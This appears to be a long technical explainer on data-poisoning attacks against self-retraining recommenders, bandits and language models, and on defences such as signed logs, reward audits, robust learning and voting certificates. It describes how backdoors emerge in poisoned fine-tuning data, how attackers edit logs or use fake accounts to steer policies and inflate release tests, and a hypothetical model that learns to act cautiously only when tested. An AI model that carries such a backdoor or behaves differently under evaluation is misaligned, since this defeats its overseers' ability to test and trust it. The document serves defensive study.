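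The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. In the poisoned records, a model gamed the criteria for a task under a prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading. After training on these records alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up four fifths of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7% under that prompt but stayed at about 4.5% under an ordinary one.

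In a self-retraining system, a backdoor could appear months after the attacker has stopped. This could happen when the company launches a new feature and the attacker's accounts supply nearly all the early records. The first retrained version might pass every test, but as ordinary users add similar records without the trigger, a later version trained on the whole pool could acquire the backdoor. In an established service, the log would already contain plenty of ordinary records, so the backdoor could appear in the first retrained version.

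Nobody has tested this over several retraining cycles. Clarke and colleagues mixed the poisoned and clean records in a single training run that started from the original model, so their result doesn't show what happens when an operator fine-tunes an already poisoned model on new, clean logs alone. They used small models, and the effect did not occur in every case. In a test with risky financial advice, the poisoned records alone made the model misaligned, and adding clean data mainly confined the behaviour to prompts with the trigger.

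## Checking logs and new policies before release

The overnight attack works because the site cannot detect changes to its stored clicks. This is the easiest part of the problem to fix.

### Making edits to the log visible

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from data, and nobody can feasibly alter the data without changing the code. A site can hash each new record together with the previous hash, so that every hash depends on all earlier records. If the site sends the latest hash to a separate machine every few minutes, an intruder who later edits a click covered by one of those hashes cannot make the log match what the other machine received.

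Checking such a chain means reading all of it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the hashes in a tree instead. The records are at the bottom, each hash above them covers the two below it, and the top hash covers the whole log. To prove that a record is still in the log and unaltered, the server supplies only the hashes that branch off the path from that record to the top. In a log of 80 million records, this proof takes 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a chain. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. The prototype handled 1,750 records a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. Cursor's autocomplete averages about 4,600 requests a second, so the computing load is unlikely to stop most services from doing this.

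Operators still need to check the log. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommend an append-only, signed database. The operator should verify the database's certificate whenever a training run opens it and, if the check fails, stop the training and audit the database.

A signature protects a record only from the moment of signing. An attacker who tampers with the earlier step that joins a click to the article shown can get a false record into the signed log. A fake reader can also poison the log, because the site records their click exactly as it happened. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client could insert garbage. They also describe a way to delete old records under agreed rules and prove that nothing else was deleted. This method would not stop the attack in *UBA-ORL*,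 where the attacker's deletion request is legitimate.

### Auditing a sample of rewards

An operator can also compare the log with a second record that the intruder cannot reach, such as the web server's file of page requests. If both records are complete, software can compare every entry. Sampling is useful when each check takes work, for example, when someone has to piece together a visit from several systems.

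Random sampling is good at finding large attacks and poor at finding small ones. If an attacker has altered 82 of 8,000 records, as in the largest attack on Yahoo's log, checking 100 at random finds at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − 82/8,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 64%.

For the attack that altered nine records, the figure is only 11%. The operator would have to check nearly 2,300 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the nine.

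The operator could detect the three attacks by Ma and colleagues much more easily by sampling only recorded clicks, because all the false records were clicks and the log had only about 251 genuine ones. Checking a random 100 of the 260 recorded clicks would find at least one of the nine false ones about 99% of the time. An attacker who expected this could instead change rivals' clicks to no-clicks, which would hide the false records among more than 7,700 no-clicks. The operator could catch that by also sampling clicks from the second record and checking that they appear in the log.

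Audited rewards can also replace the suspect ones in training. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, studied a bandit without contexts that can spend resources to see the true reward of any action it takes. They measured *regret*, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Without an attack, a good learner's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T.

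Their simplest method, Secure-ETC, starts with an exploration phase in which it verifies every reward, until it has identified the best action with a confidence of 1 − 1/T. It then takes that action for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so the attacker has nothing left to corrupt. If Δᵢ is the difference in average reward between the best action and action *i*, then, up to constant factors,

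expected regret ≤ Σ log T / Δᵢ and expected verifications ≤ Σ log T / Δᵢ².

The regret is of the same order as without an attack, even if the attacker can alter every unverified reward. Rangi and colleagues also proved that the number of verifications must grow at least as fast as log T to guarantee this against every attacker.

The number of checks grows slowly with the length of the run, but it is large when actions have similar average rewards. For two articles with click rates of 5% and 4%, Δ is 0.01, so 1/Δ² is 10,000. Over a million displays, the formula gives about 138,000 checks, before multiplying by the constant factor. Halving the difference between the click rates would quadruple that number.

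A fixed limit on checks gives a weaker guarantee. With N checks, K actions and an attacker who can alter all unchecked feedback, the worst-case regret is at least proportional to T√(K/N). For 20 articles and 2,000 checks, the square root is 0.1, and four times as many checks would halve it. This is consistent with the first result, which holds the differences between actions fixed as T grows, because the worst case here has differences too small for N checks to detect.

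A news site would find the method hard to use as it stands, because new articles arrive every day and the site would have to keep restarting the exploration phase. Verification also assumes that a true reward exists somewhere. If someone edited the log, the second record may supply that reward. But a fake reader's click really happened, so the operator would have to verify the reader instead.

### Filters and limits on accounts

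The NSA and its partners also recommend removing statistically unusual records before every training run, but unusual records can be genuine. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) points out that clean data is much harder to tell from corrupted data when genuine rewards are sometimes extreme. Hu and colleagues' stealthy attack on world models defeated both a detector and a filter of this kind. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

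The NSA and its partners also suggest that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt ones an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but an attacker can work slowly, for example by deleting one click every few days. The NSA and its partners also advise adding clean data to outnumber the poison when there are few poisoned examples, but Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can bring out a hidden backdoor.

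Limiting how much each account can contribute is a simple way to reduce the influence of a person who rates everything. If a chatbot's operator counted at most five ratings per account, an attacker who needed 200 ratings would need 40 accounts. Such limits do little against attacks that already spread their activity across many accounts. The fake accounts in the Amazon Beauty test made about nine interactions each, and a limit low enough to affect them would probably discard a lot of genuine data too.

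### Scoring a candidate on the poisoned log

After training, the operator has to decide whether the new policy is better than the current one. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a policy would perform from records that a different policy collected. A common method, called importance sampling, gives each record the weight

probability that the new policy takes the logged action / probability that the old policy took it,

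and averages weight × reward over the whole log.

False rewards in the log distort the estimate. If a site chose among 20 articles at random and the candidate policy always shows article 8, records of article 8 have a weight of 20 and all others have a weight of 0. In a log of 8,000 records, each false click on article 8 raises the candidate's estimated click rate by 20/8,000, or 0.25 percentage points, so 82 false clicks raise it by 20.5 points. The same false clicks that led the learner to choose article 8 by mistake also make that choice appear very successful.

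Holding back part of the log for testing does not solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a training method for language models that splits its dataset in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate model and the other to test the candidate's safety, and it returns no model if the test is inconclusive. The split guards against a candidate that only fits the quirks of its training records, but poison already in the dataset ends up in both parts. If the held-back part were a fifth of the log, it would contain about 16 of the 82 false clicks, and the estimate would rise by about as much as before.

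Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, looked for the changes that distort such estimates most. Their attacker knows the log, the policy and the estimator, and alters recorded states by small amounts to avoid detection. They calculated how quickly the estimate responds to each record and altered the most influential ones. The table gives the resulting error as a percentage of the original estimate, with ranges for 95% confidence intervals:

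| Simulated task | Fitted Q values | Unnormalised weights | Normalised weights | Q values and weights combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | 0.9–1.0 | 9–11 | 0.7 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV treatment | 343–441 | 1.4–2.4 | 0–0.1 | 140–893 |
| Grid world | 95–98 | 97–98 | 0 | 25.5–27.3 |
| Balancing a pole | 0 | over 4 billion | under 0.1 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | under 0.1 | 98–100 | 100 | under 0.1 |

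The error of over 4 billion per cent is possible because the weights multiply from step to step. The evaluator also had to estimate how often the old policy took each action, and the altered states distorted that estimate. Lobo and colleagues kept the estimated probabilities at 0.01 or above, but one step can still multiply a weight by 100, and three steps by a million. An operator who records the true probabilities in a signed log when serving would not have to estimate them.

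Normalised weights, which the evaluator divides by their total, resisted the attacks in four of the five tasks but failed completely in Mountain Car, where fitted Q values hardly changed. Comparing two kinds of estimate might therefore expose an attack, although each attack here targeted a single estimator and an attacker could try to fool both. It is unclear how many records the attacker altered. Lobo and colleagues write that altering 3–5% was enough to cause the largest errors, but they label the table of those errors with a share of 1.0, which by their definition means every record. Separate tests with 5% of records altered also produced large errors.

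An attacker who can add invented records has an easier task. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied a release test that approves a candidate policy only if an estimated lower confidence bound on its return is at least the current policy's return. They used logs of 1,500 runs from a small grid world and a simulator of diabetes treatment. In the simulator, the current policy had an average return of 0.218 and the candidate 0.145. The attacker added copies of a single invented run with a perfect return and the largest possible weight.

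With normalised weights, one invented run was enough for the worse policy to pass in both tasks. If the genuine runs' weights total 1,500 and the invented run has a weight of 15,000, it makes up 91% of the weighted average. Lobo and colleagues' attacker could only make small changes to existing records, which may be why normalised weights looked safer in their study. With unnormalised weights, 49 invented runs were needed, but this doesn't make that version better, because it subtracts a safety margin proportional to the largest possible weight and so would also reject many good policies.

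Ozisik and Thomas's remedy, Panacea, caps the weights. With the cap, an attacker in the diabetes simulation with normalised weights needed 65 invented runs instead of one. The operator has to supply an upper limit on the number of invented runs and choose an acceptable distortion of the bound. When Ozisik and Thomas set the acceptable distortion to 1, with returns ranging from 0 to 1, a single invented run was again enough. A low cap also makes good policies less likely to pass. Deleting suspicious runs instead is unsafe, because an invented run may look like a rare event that the policy needs to learn from.

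### Tests that use other evidence

A *trusted test set* consists of responses that the operator collects from people they know, rather than from the log, and stores where the training pipeline cannot change them. It detects general damage well but can miss an attack on a narrow target. The middling type of reader in the Yahoo test made 106 of 163,667 visits, so a random test set of 1,000 visits would have a 52% chance of containing none of them. A test set without the trigger would also miss a backdoor, and some poisoned language models kept their ordinary benchmark scores.

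In a small live trial, the operator gives the new policy to a few visitors and compares their responses with everyone else's. The fewer choices an attack changes, the longer the trial takes to detect it. Suppose 1% of visitors take part, and each changed choice lowers the chance of a click from 4% to 3%. At the rate of visits in Ma and colleagues' data, a trial with the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real drop) would take about 14 hours to detect an attack that changed half of all choices. It would take about four weeks to detect the attack that changed 7.5% of them, which is too long for Cursor or a site that retrains every night. An attacker's fake accounts can also take part in the trial and click on the attacker's article.

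Comparing the new policy's choices with the previous policy's is quicker, because it needs no responses. The operator runs both policies on the same sample of visits and counts how often their choices differ. A sample of 1,000 visits gives the share of changed choices to within about 3 percentage points. Ma and colleagues suggest that defenders could use an attack's side effects in this way to detect it. But the operator doesn't have the policy that a clean log would have produced, so the count includes ordinary changes in readers' tastes. If 10% of choices change on a normal night, an attack that changes half of all choices would stand out, but one that changes 7.5% might not. Listing the changes by article would help, since an attack that promotes one article moves many readers to it at once. A slow attack could pass every nightly comparison, so the operator should also compare each policy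 with a much older one.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of a model after discovering a problem, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It limits the damage from attacks that somebody notices, but not from a backdoor that stays hidden. It also leaves the poisoned records in the log, so the next retraining cycle could bring the problem back. The operator has to find and remove them. If each new model builds on the last one's weights, the operator also has to restart from a version that never trained on the poisoned records. Tracking where each record came from and which versions used it makes this much easier.

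### How long a test result stays valid

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2026, argues that today's evaluations work because developers freeze a model before testing it and then release that same model. If the model's weights keep changing in response to users, the test results no longer describe the model in use.

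The essay illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. It becomes better at exploiting software vulnerabilities by discussing them with security researchers. Users who object to its refusals often have legitimate reasons, so it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. None of this requires an attacker, although someone trying to weaken the refusals could imitate the legitimate users. Continuous testing does not fully solve the problem, because the model might learn from the tests how to pass them.

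The essay proposes four responses:

- *Drift bounds.* The deployed model must stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and exceeding it triggers a new evaluation.
- *Update logs.* The developer records what the model learned in deployment, so that investigators can trace changes in its behaviour.
- *Separate components.* The parts of the model responsible for safe behaviour stay fixed while other parts learn.
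- *Continuous certification.* Regulators monitor the model throughout its use instead of approving it once.

The essay also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, which might reveal a problem before the model's behaviour changes. It reports no experiments and doesn't describe any of the four proposals as fully developed. Drift bounds and nightly comparisons could both miss a backdoor.

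According to the essay, continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models and may be some way off. Cursor's retraining cycle falls between continual learning and conventional releases. The company freezes and tests each version but may replace it after about five hours, so an outside evaluation that took three weeks could end up describing a model about 100 versions out of date.

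## Learning methods that tolerate corrupted data

A site that cannot find every false record can still limit the harm by using a learning method that limits the influence of any small group of records. Researchers judge these methods by the guaranteed limit on how far the trained policy's expected reward can fall below the best policy's when an attacker has altered at most a share ε of the log. Suppose two articles have 1,000 displays each and an attacker has altered at most 10 of the 2,000 records, so ε is 0.5%. Ten edits can change the difference between the recorded click rates by at most 1 percentage point. A site that shows the article with the higher recorded rate therefore loses at most 1 point, apart from chance variation.

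The attacker may still succeed, since ten edits may be enough to put the target article first if its true click rate is within a percentage point of the leader's. A limit on average loss also does little to protect small groups. If a policy showed the middling type of reader in the Yahoo test only articles they would never click, the site might lose well under 0.1% of its clicks.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues showed that some environments resist certain attacks because of their structure. In other environments, any protection has to come from the learning method.

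### Two results that seem to conflict

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, constructed a bandit algorithm that keeps working when an attacker corrupts some of the rewards. Liu and Shroff's step-by-step attack defeats any good bandit algorithm, and the total change it makes to the rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The two results are compatible because the attackers act at different moments and their corruption is measured differently.

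One of Lykouris and colleagues' examples is click fraud, in which a bot keeps searching for terms that bring up a rival's advertisement and never clicks on it. In each round of their model, the learner sets a probability for each action. The attacker sees these probabilities and the reward each action would earn, and can change any of the rewards before the learner draws its action. The corruption level C is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any action's reward, whether or not the learner takes that action.

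Liu and Shroff's attacker waits for the learner to choose an action. If the learner chooses the target action, the attacker does nothing; otherwise, the attacker subtracts enough from the reward to make the chosen action look worse than the target. The attacker sees the true rewards but doesn't know each action's true average, so the attacker estimates the gap between the two actions' averages and adds a safety margin, which shrinks as data accumulate.

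Suppose the best action earns 0.8 on average and the attacker's target action earns 0.2, and the learner tries the best action 100 times in 10,000 rounds before settling on the target. An attacker who subtracts 0.7 from the reward each time the learner tries the best action changes the rewards by 70 in total. An attacker who had to act before the learner chose would have to lower the best action's reward in all 10,000 rounds, a total of 7,000. Liu and Shroff's attack needs little corruption because a good learner soon stops trying actions that seem worse.

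### How a bandit can survive

A common bandit algorithm tries all the actions in rotation and permanently drops an action once its average reward is clearly too low. Because it makes these decisions early, an attacker who corrupts a few early rounds can get the best action eliminated. Lykouris and colleagues prevent this by running several versions of the algorithm side by side. Slower versions require more evidence before dropping an action and are used in fewer rounds. If the learner picks a particular version with 1% probability each round, that version receives on average 1% of the corruption, so 100 units of corruption become about one. When a slow version drops an action, the faster versions drop it too.

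Lykouris and colleagues developed a bandit algorithm whose lost reward grows in proportion to C, the total amount by which an attacker corrupts the rewards. They proved that this growth is unavoidable for any algorithm whose loss without an attacker grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved on their method, and *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) presents an algorithm that matches the known lower limits on lost reward both with and without corruption.

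Picking versions at random doesn't help against an attacker who sees the choice before acting. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that a learner can survive this attacker too, at a higher price. If the operator knows the attacker's total budget C, the learner drops an action only when its recorded average is below the highest one by more than

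2(√(log(2KT/δ) / N) + C/N),

where K is the number of actions, T the number of rounds, N the number of times the learner has tried the action, and δ the accepted risk of failure. The first term inside the brackets allows for chance and the second for tampering. An attacker with a budget of 10 can shift an average over 1,000 trials by at most 0.01.

The wider margin makes the learner keep trying inferior actions for longer, which lowers its reward even when nobody attacks. It also forces the attacker to tamper more, because the attack requires tampering every time the learner tries an action other than the target.

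If the operator doesn't know the attacker's budget C, Wang and colleagues' method limits the loss to roughly √(KT) + KC². Over a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000. Ignoring constant factors, this learner may lose about 1,000 in reward without any attack, but an attacker needs a budget of around 1,000, instead of 14, to ruin it. In Lykouris and colleagues' model, ruining a good robust algorithm takes a budget proportional to T. Liu and Shroff's claim that no good algorithm is robust therefore applies to algorithms that lose very little reward when nobody attacks.

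*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) studies the same kind of attacker when the learner estimates rewards from a description of each action, as some news recommenders do.

### Which case a stored log resembles

An intruder who edits a stored log is closer to Liu and Shroff's attacker, because the log shows the site's choices and randomizing them no longer hides them from the intruder. The operator is also worse off than Wang and colleagues' learner in one respect, because the site cannot collect more data on a doubtful article until the next retraining cycle.

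Fake readers also see the article before they decide whether to click, but each visit takes them some effort whatever the site shows. Lykouris and colleagues likewise count corruption regardless of what is shown. With rewards between 0 and 1, a fake visit adds at most 1 to C, so their guarantee applies with C no larger than the number of fake visits. Random choice therefore gives some protection against fake accounts, though none against an intruder.

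Most of these algorithms update after every round. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) extends one of them to learners that can use data only after a full batch is complete, and describes this as the first study of corrupted rewards in that setting. The periods between the algorithm's decisions grow over the run, so a site that retrains every night would have to combine more and more nights into one period.

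### What nobody can guarantee from a fixed log

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied learning multi-step policies from a log. Their attacker inspects the whole log, then chooses a fraction ε of the records and replaces them with arbitrary data. If *d* numbers describe each state-action pair and a task lasts H steps, no learning method can guarantee a loss smaller than about *d*Hε in every environment.

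A one-step example shows where the *d* comes from. Suppose a log has 400 records for each of 20 articles, and the attacker may alter 1% of these 8,000 records, or 80. Adding 80 false clicks across the whole log would raise the average click rate by 1 percentage point. If the attacker puts them all on one article, that article's rate rises by 20 points, for example from 3% to 23%.

Suppose another article has a genuine rate of 13%. If the site trusts the log, it shows the first article and may lose 10 points. If it distrusts the log, it shows the second and loses 10 points if the 23% was genuine. The log is the same in both cases, so no calculation from it can show which article is better. This attack is about the same size as the largest one on Yahoo's front page, which used 82 false clicks.

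The problem gets worse when the log covers more combinations of state and action. With 100 combinations, at least one has no more than 1% of the records, so an attacker who can corrupt 1% of the log can replace every record of that combination. The lower limit holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and the operator plans in advance how often to collect each combination.

Good coverage lets a learner come close to this limit. Zhang and colleagues' method works backwards from the last step, estimating Q values with a form of regression that resists outliers. Its loss is at most

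(a term that shrinks as the log grows) + *c*(σ + H)H²ε/ξ,

where *c* is a constant, σ measures the noise in the rewards and ξ measures coverage. For a tabular learner, ξ is the share of the log that belongs to the rarest combination. The ratio ε/ξ is then the number of corrupted records divided by the number of records for that combination. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not reduce this second term.

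The formula shows what the loss depends on, but it is less useful for calculating the loss. Suppose a task has ten steps and earns at most 1 per step, with little noise and *c* = 1. The second term is then about 1,000ε/ξ, which is below the maximum reward of 10 only if ε/ξ is below 1%. If the rarest combination had 400 records, four corrupt records anywhere in the log would make the guarantee meaningless.

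### Why the operator has to assume a level of corruption

Few real logs cover everything well. When coverage is incomplete, Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the estimated value of poorly covered actions, so that the policy prefers actions with more evidence. This policy is nearly as good as any policy whose actions the log covers well, but the part of the loss caused by corruption now grows with √ε instead of ε. Cutting the corruption to a hundredth therefore cuts that part of the loss only to a tenth.

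The operator needs to know ε, or an upper limit on it, to set the penalty. Zhang and colleagues proved that no method avoids this requirement when coverage is incomplete. Suppose a log has 100 displays of article A with 60 clicks, and 900 displays of article B with 450 clicks. If the log is clean, A is better, by 60% to 50%. If an attacker has turned 20 of A's no-clicks into clicks, A's true rate is 40% and B is better. A learner that always ends up with the best article on clean data has to choose A from this log, which is wrong if the attack happened. A larger log with the same proportions would not show whether it had.

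A site that retrains on its own traffic can test a doubtful action by taking it more often during the next cycle and comparing the results, which a one-off training run can't do. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about learners that can still collect data. The new evidence helps only if the attacker doesn't alter it too, so the records for doubtful actions are worth verifying first.

### Giving less weight to isolated records

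Zhang and colleagues' results cover models that are linear in their descriptions, and they had no practical version for neural networks. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to much wider classes of model. In this paper, the attacker alters rewards and next states during data collection, so a false record can change what happens later in the same episode, unlike an edit to a finished log.

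Their method reduces the weight of records that have little support from the rest of the log, because a false record does the most damage where there is nothing to contradict it. Each record gets a weight of 1/σᵢ², where

σᵢ² = max(1, uncertaintyᵢ/α)

and α is a setting. The uncertainty is high if two models that agree on most of the log could still disagree about this record. In a linear model, it is about one divided by the square root of the number of similar records. With α = 0.1, a record with 100 similar ones has an uncertainty of 0.1 and keeps its full weight, while a record with only four has an uncertainty of 0.5 and gets a weight of one fifth. Each weight depends on the others, so the method recalculates them until they settle.

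If the total corruption is ζ and the log has *n* episodes, the extra loss is proportional to ζ/*n* times a factor that grows as coverage gets worse. For linear models, this nearly matches the lower bound. Corruption of up to about √*n*, or 100 in a log of 10,000 episodes, adds no more error than limited data already does, up to a constant factor.

In the practical version, ten neural networks estimate the Q values, and the amount by which they disagree about a record serves as its uncertainty. Ye and colleagues compared this with the same method without weights on three simulated robots. The table gives the average return after calculated attacks:

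| Robot | What the attacker altered | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Rewards | 1,017 | 243 |
| Half-Cheetah | Next states | 4,144 | −87 |
| Walker2d | Rewards | 1,433 | 606 |
| Walker2d | Next states | 946 | 506 |
| Hopper | Rewards | 751 | 651 |
| Hopper | Next states | 931 | 718 |

Over these six tests and six more with random corruption, the average return was 2,213 with weights and 1,084 without. About two thirds of the improvement came from Half-Cheetah. A lot of damage remained even with the weights. Half-Cheetah scored 7,300 when the reward corruption was random, but 1,017 when an attacker had calculated it.

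The theory requires the operator to know ζ. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues instead tuned α, which would be harder for an operator whose only test data came from the poisoned log. Giving isolated records less weight could also make the policy worse for unusual readers, since their genuine records are isolated too.

An operator with some trusted records can use them to decide how much weight each training record gets. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes a method for policies that imitate demonstrations. The method trains a classifier on a small vetted set and gives more weight to demonstrations that resemble that set. The operator doesn't need to know how the attacker altered the data, but legitimate behaviour missing from the vetted set might also lose weight.

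### Corrupted preferences

When people compare pairs of replies instead of scoring them, the learner also has to infer the rewards from the comparisons. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can alter a share ε of the comparisons by flipping the preference, changing the items compared, or both.

If coverage is good, the method first filters out comparisons with suspicious descriptions. It then fits a reward model to the share 1 − ε of the remaining comparisons that the model fits best, alternating between selecting those comparisons and refitting the model to them. A robust offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the estimated rewards. If coverage is weaker, the method considers a range of plausible reward models and chooses a policy cautiously.

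The guarantee depends heavily on what the log covers:

| Coverage condition | Loss grows roughly with | Effect of cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| The log covers every direction in the descriptions | ε | Loss falls to about 1/100 |
| The log covers a good policy, by a measure called the generalised coverage ratio | √ε | Loss falls to 1/10 |
| The log covers a good policy, by the measure that Zhang and colleagues used | ε^(1/4) | Loss falls to about 1/3 |

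These results are for linear models, and the method needs an estimate of ε. Dropping the worst-fitting comparisons can backfire, as a similar rule did when Hu and colleagues tested it on a simulated humanoid. It would also keep any flipped preference that agrees with the current model.

### Certificates by partition and vote

The guarantees described so far compare a policy with the best possible one, which the operator doesn't know, and they contain constants that are hard to calculate. A *certificate* is a number the operator can compute for a particular trained policy, such as how many changes to the log can be made without altering the policy's choice in a given situation.

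Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, produced the first certificates for offline reinforcement learning against general poisoning. Their method, also called COPA, divides the log's trajectories, each a complete sequence of steps, into separate parts. It trains one policy on each part, so a trajectory can influence only one policy. The policies then vote on the action in every situation.

Suppose 50 policies vote 31 to 19 for an action. An attacker who corrupts five policies can at most narrow the vote to 26 to 24, which leaves the action unchanged. Corrupting six can produce a 25–25 tie, which the tie-breaking rule then decides. These limits hold for any method of attack, because the calculation assumes that a corrupted policy votes however the attacker wants.

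COPA assigns each trajectory to a part by hashing its contents. Adding or removing a trajectory affects one part, but altering one changes its hash and usually moves it to another part, so both parts are affected. The 31–19 vote can withstand five corrupted policies, and therefore any five additions or removals, but only two alterations, or three if ties favour the winner. It would withstand any five alterations only if each altered trajectory stayed in its original part. An operator could arrange this by assigning parts according to a serial number that the attacker cannot change.

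Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies can withstand the corruption of at most 25. Splitting the data into more parts raises this limit but leaves each policy with less data. An intruder can also reach the limit quickly, because altering one record counts as much as rewriting the whole trajectory. Like Wang and Feizi's guarantee, the certificate doesn't carry over to the next retraining cycle, because an attack that changes any action also changes the next log.

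In tasks where the right action rarely changes from one moment to the next, the policies can pool their votes over recent steps. In an example from Wu and colleagues, six policies split three against three at the current step, so corrupting one policy could change the action. When the votes from the latest seven steps are pooled, the count is 36 to 6, and corrupting two policies would not change the action. Pooling helped in Freeway, a video game about crossing a busy road. It often weakened the certificates in Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, and in a driving simulation.

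### Certifying the total reward

A certificate for one action doesn't limit how much an attack can reduce the total reward over a whole task. If the attacker changes one action, the system reaches states that the clean policy never visited, where the votes may be closer and the next action easier to change.

COPA deals with this by searching the paths an attacker could cause. For a given number of corrupted policies, it works out which actions could win the vote in the first state, follows each of them to the next state and repeats the process. The lowest total reward on any path is the certificate. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there can be about a million paths. The search also requires a fixed starting state, a finite set of actions and an environment without randomness. Wu and colleagues proved that when policies pool their votes over several steps, even finding the exact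 set of actions an attacker could cause is NP-complete.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that COPA's search was limited to 400 of the 2,000 steps in a full game of Freeway and 75 of the 600 in Breakout.

### Certificates from noisy training

Liu and colleagues use *differential privacy*, a technique for preventing a trained model from revealing individual records. The training program adds random noise to each adjustment of the weights, so changing a few records hardly alters the probability of ending up with any particular policy. In the simplest version, for any set of policies,

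P(trained policy is in the set, clean log) ≤ e^η × P(trained policy is in the set, poisoned log) + δ,

where δ is a very small number and η grows with the number of altered records. More noise makes η smaller. If the total reward is always between 0 and *b*, it follows that

expected reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−η) × (expected reward without poisoning − *b*δ).

With η = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the poisoned policy keeps at least 61% of the reward. The method doesn't search over paths, so it works for long tasks, random environments and continuous actions. Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies with different noise and played 500 games to estimate the expected reward. They also certified single actions by calculating how much an attacker could change the share of policies that choose each action, given the noise.

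The noise lowers performance on clean data. The table shows the results for a standard neural-network learner called DQN:

| Game | Training | Average reward on clean data | Average number of poisoned trajectories an action withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary | 20.1 | None certified |
| Freeway | COPA, 50 parts | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
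| Breakout | Ordinary | 385.4 | None certified |
| Breakout | COPA, 50 parts | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

The noisy method withstood nearly six times as many poisoned trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout, when the two methods had about the same clean reward. The loss of clean reward from adding noise also depended on the learner. With C51, the highest noise level reduced the clean reward in Breakout from 389 to 103.

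Liu and colleagues report that their method keeps the loss of reward below 50% with up to 7.17% of trajectories poisoned in Freeway and 2.05% in Breakout, compared with about 0.008% for COPA in both games. The comparison seems to mix logs of different sizes. Their Freeway log has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 trajectories, but 0.008% would be less than a tenth of one. The COPA figure must come from a much larger log, and is also for shorter games.

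The 7% figure applies when the attacker alters only a few trajectories. An intruder with access to the stored log could instead poison all 976 trajectories by changing one record in each, or about 0.05% of the log's 2 million records. Liu and colleagues have a separate certificate for edits to individual records. For the same certified reward, it tolerates about ten times as many altered records as the trajectory certificate tolerates altered trajectories. For Freeway, that suggests roughly 700 edits, or 0.035% of the log.

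A certificate that only caps the loss at 50% also allows an attacker to do a lot of damage, in addition to the reward already lost to the noise. Certificates for single actions are more useful against a narrow attack. A site could compute one whenever a reader arrives and fall back on a safe default if the vote is too close. This might catch a backdoor unknown to the operator, if the poisoned records reached only some of the policies and the trigger split the vote.
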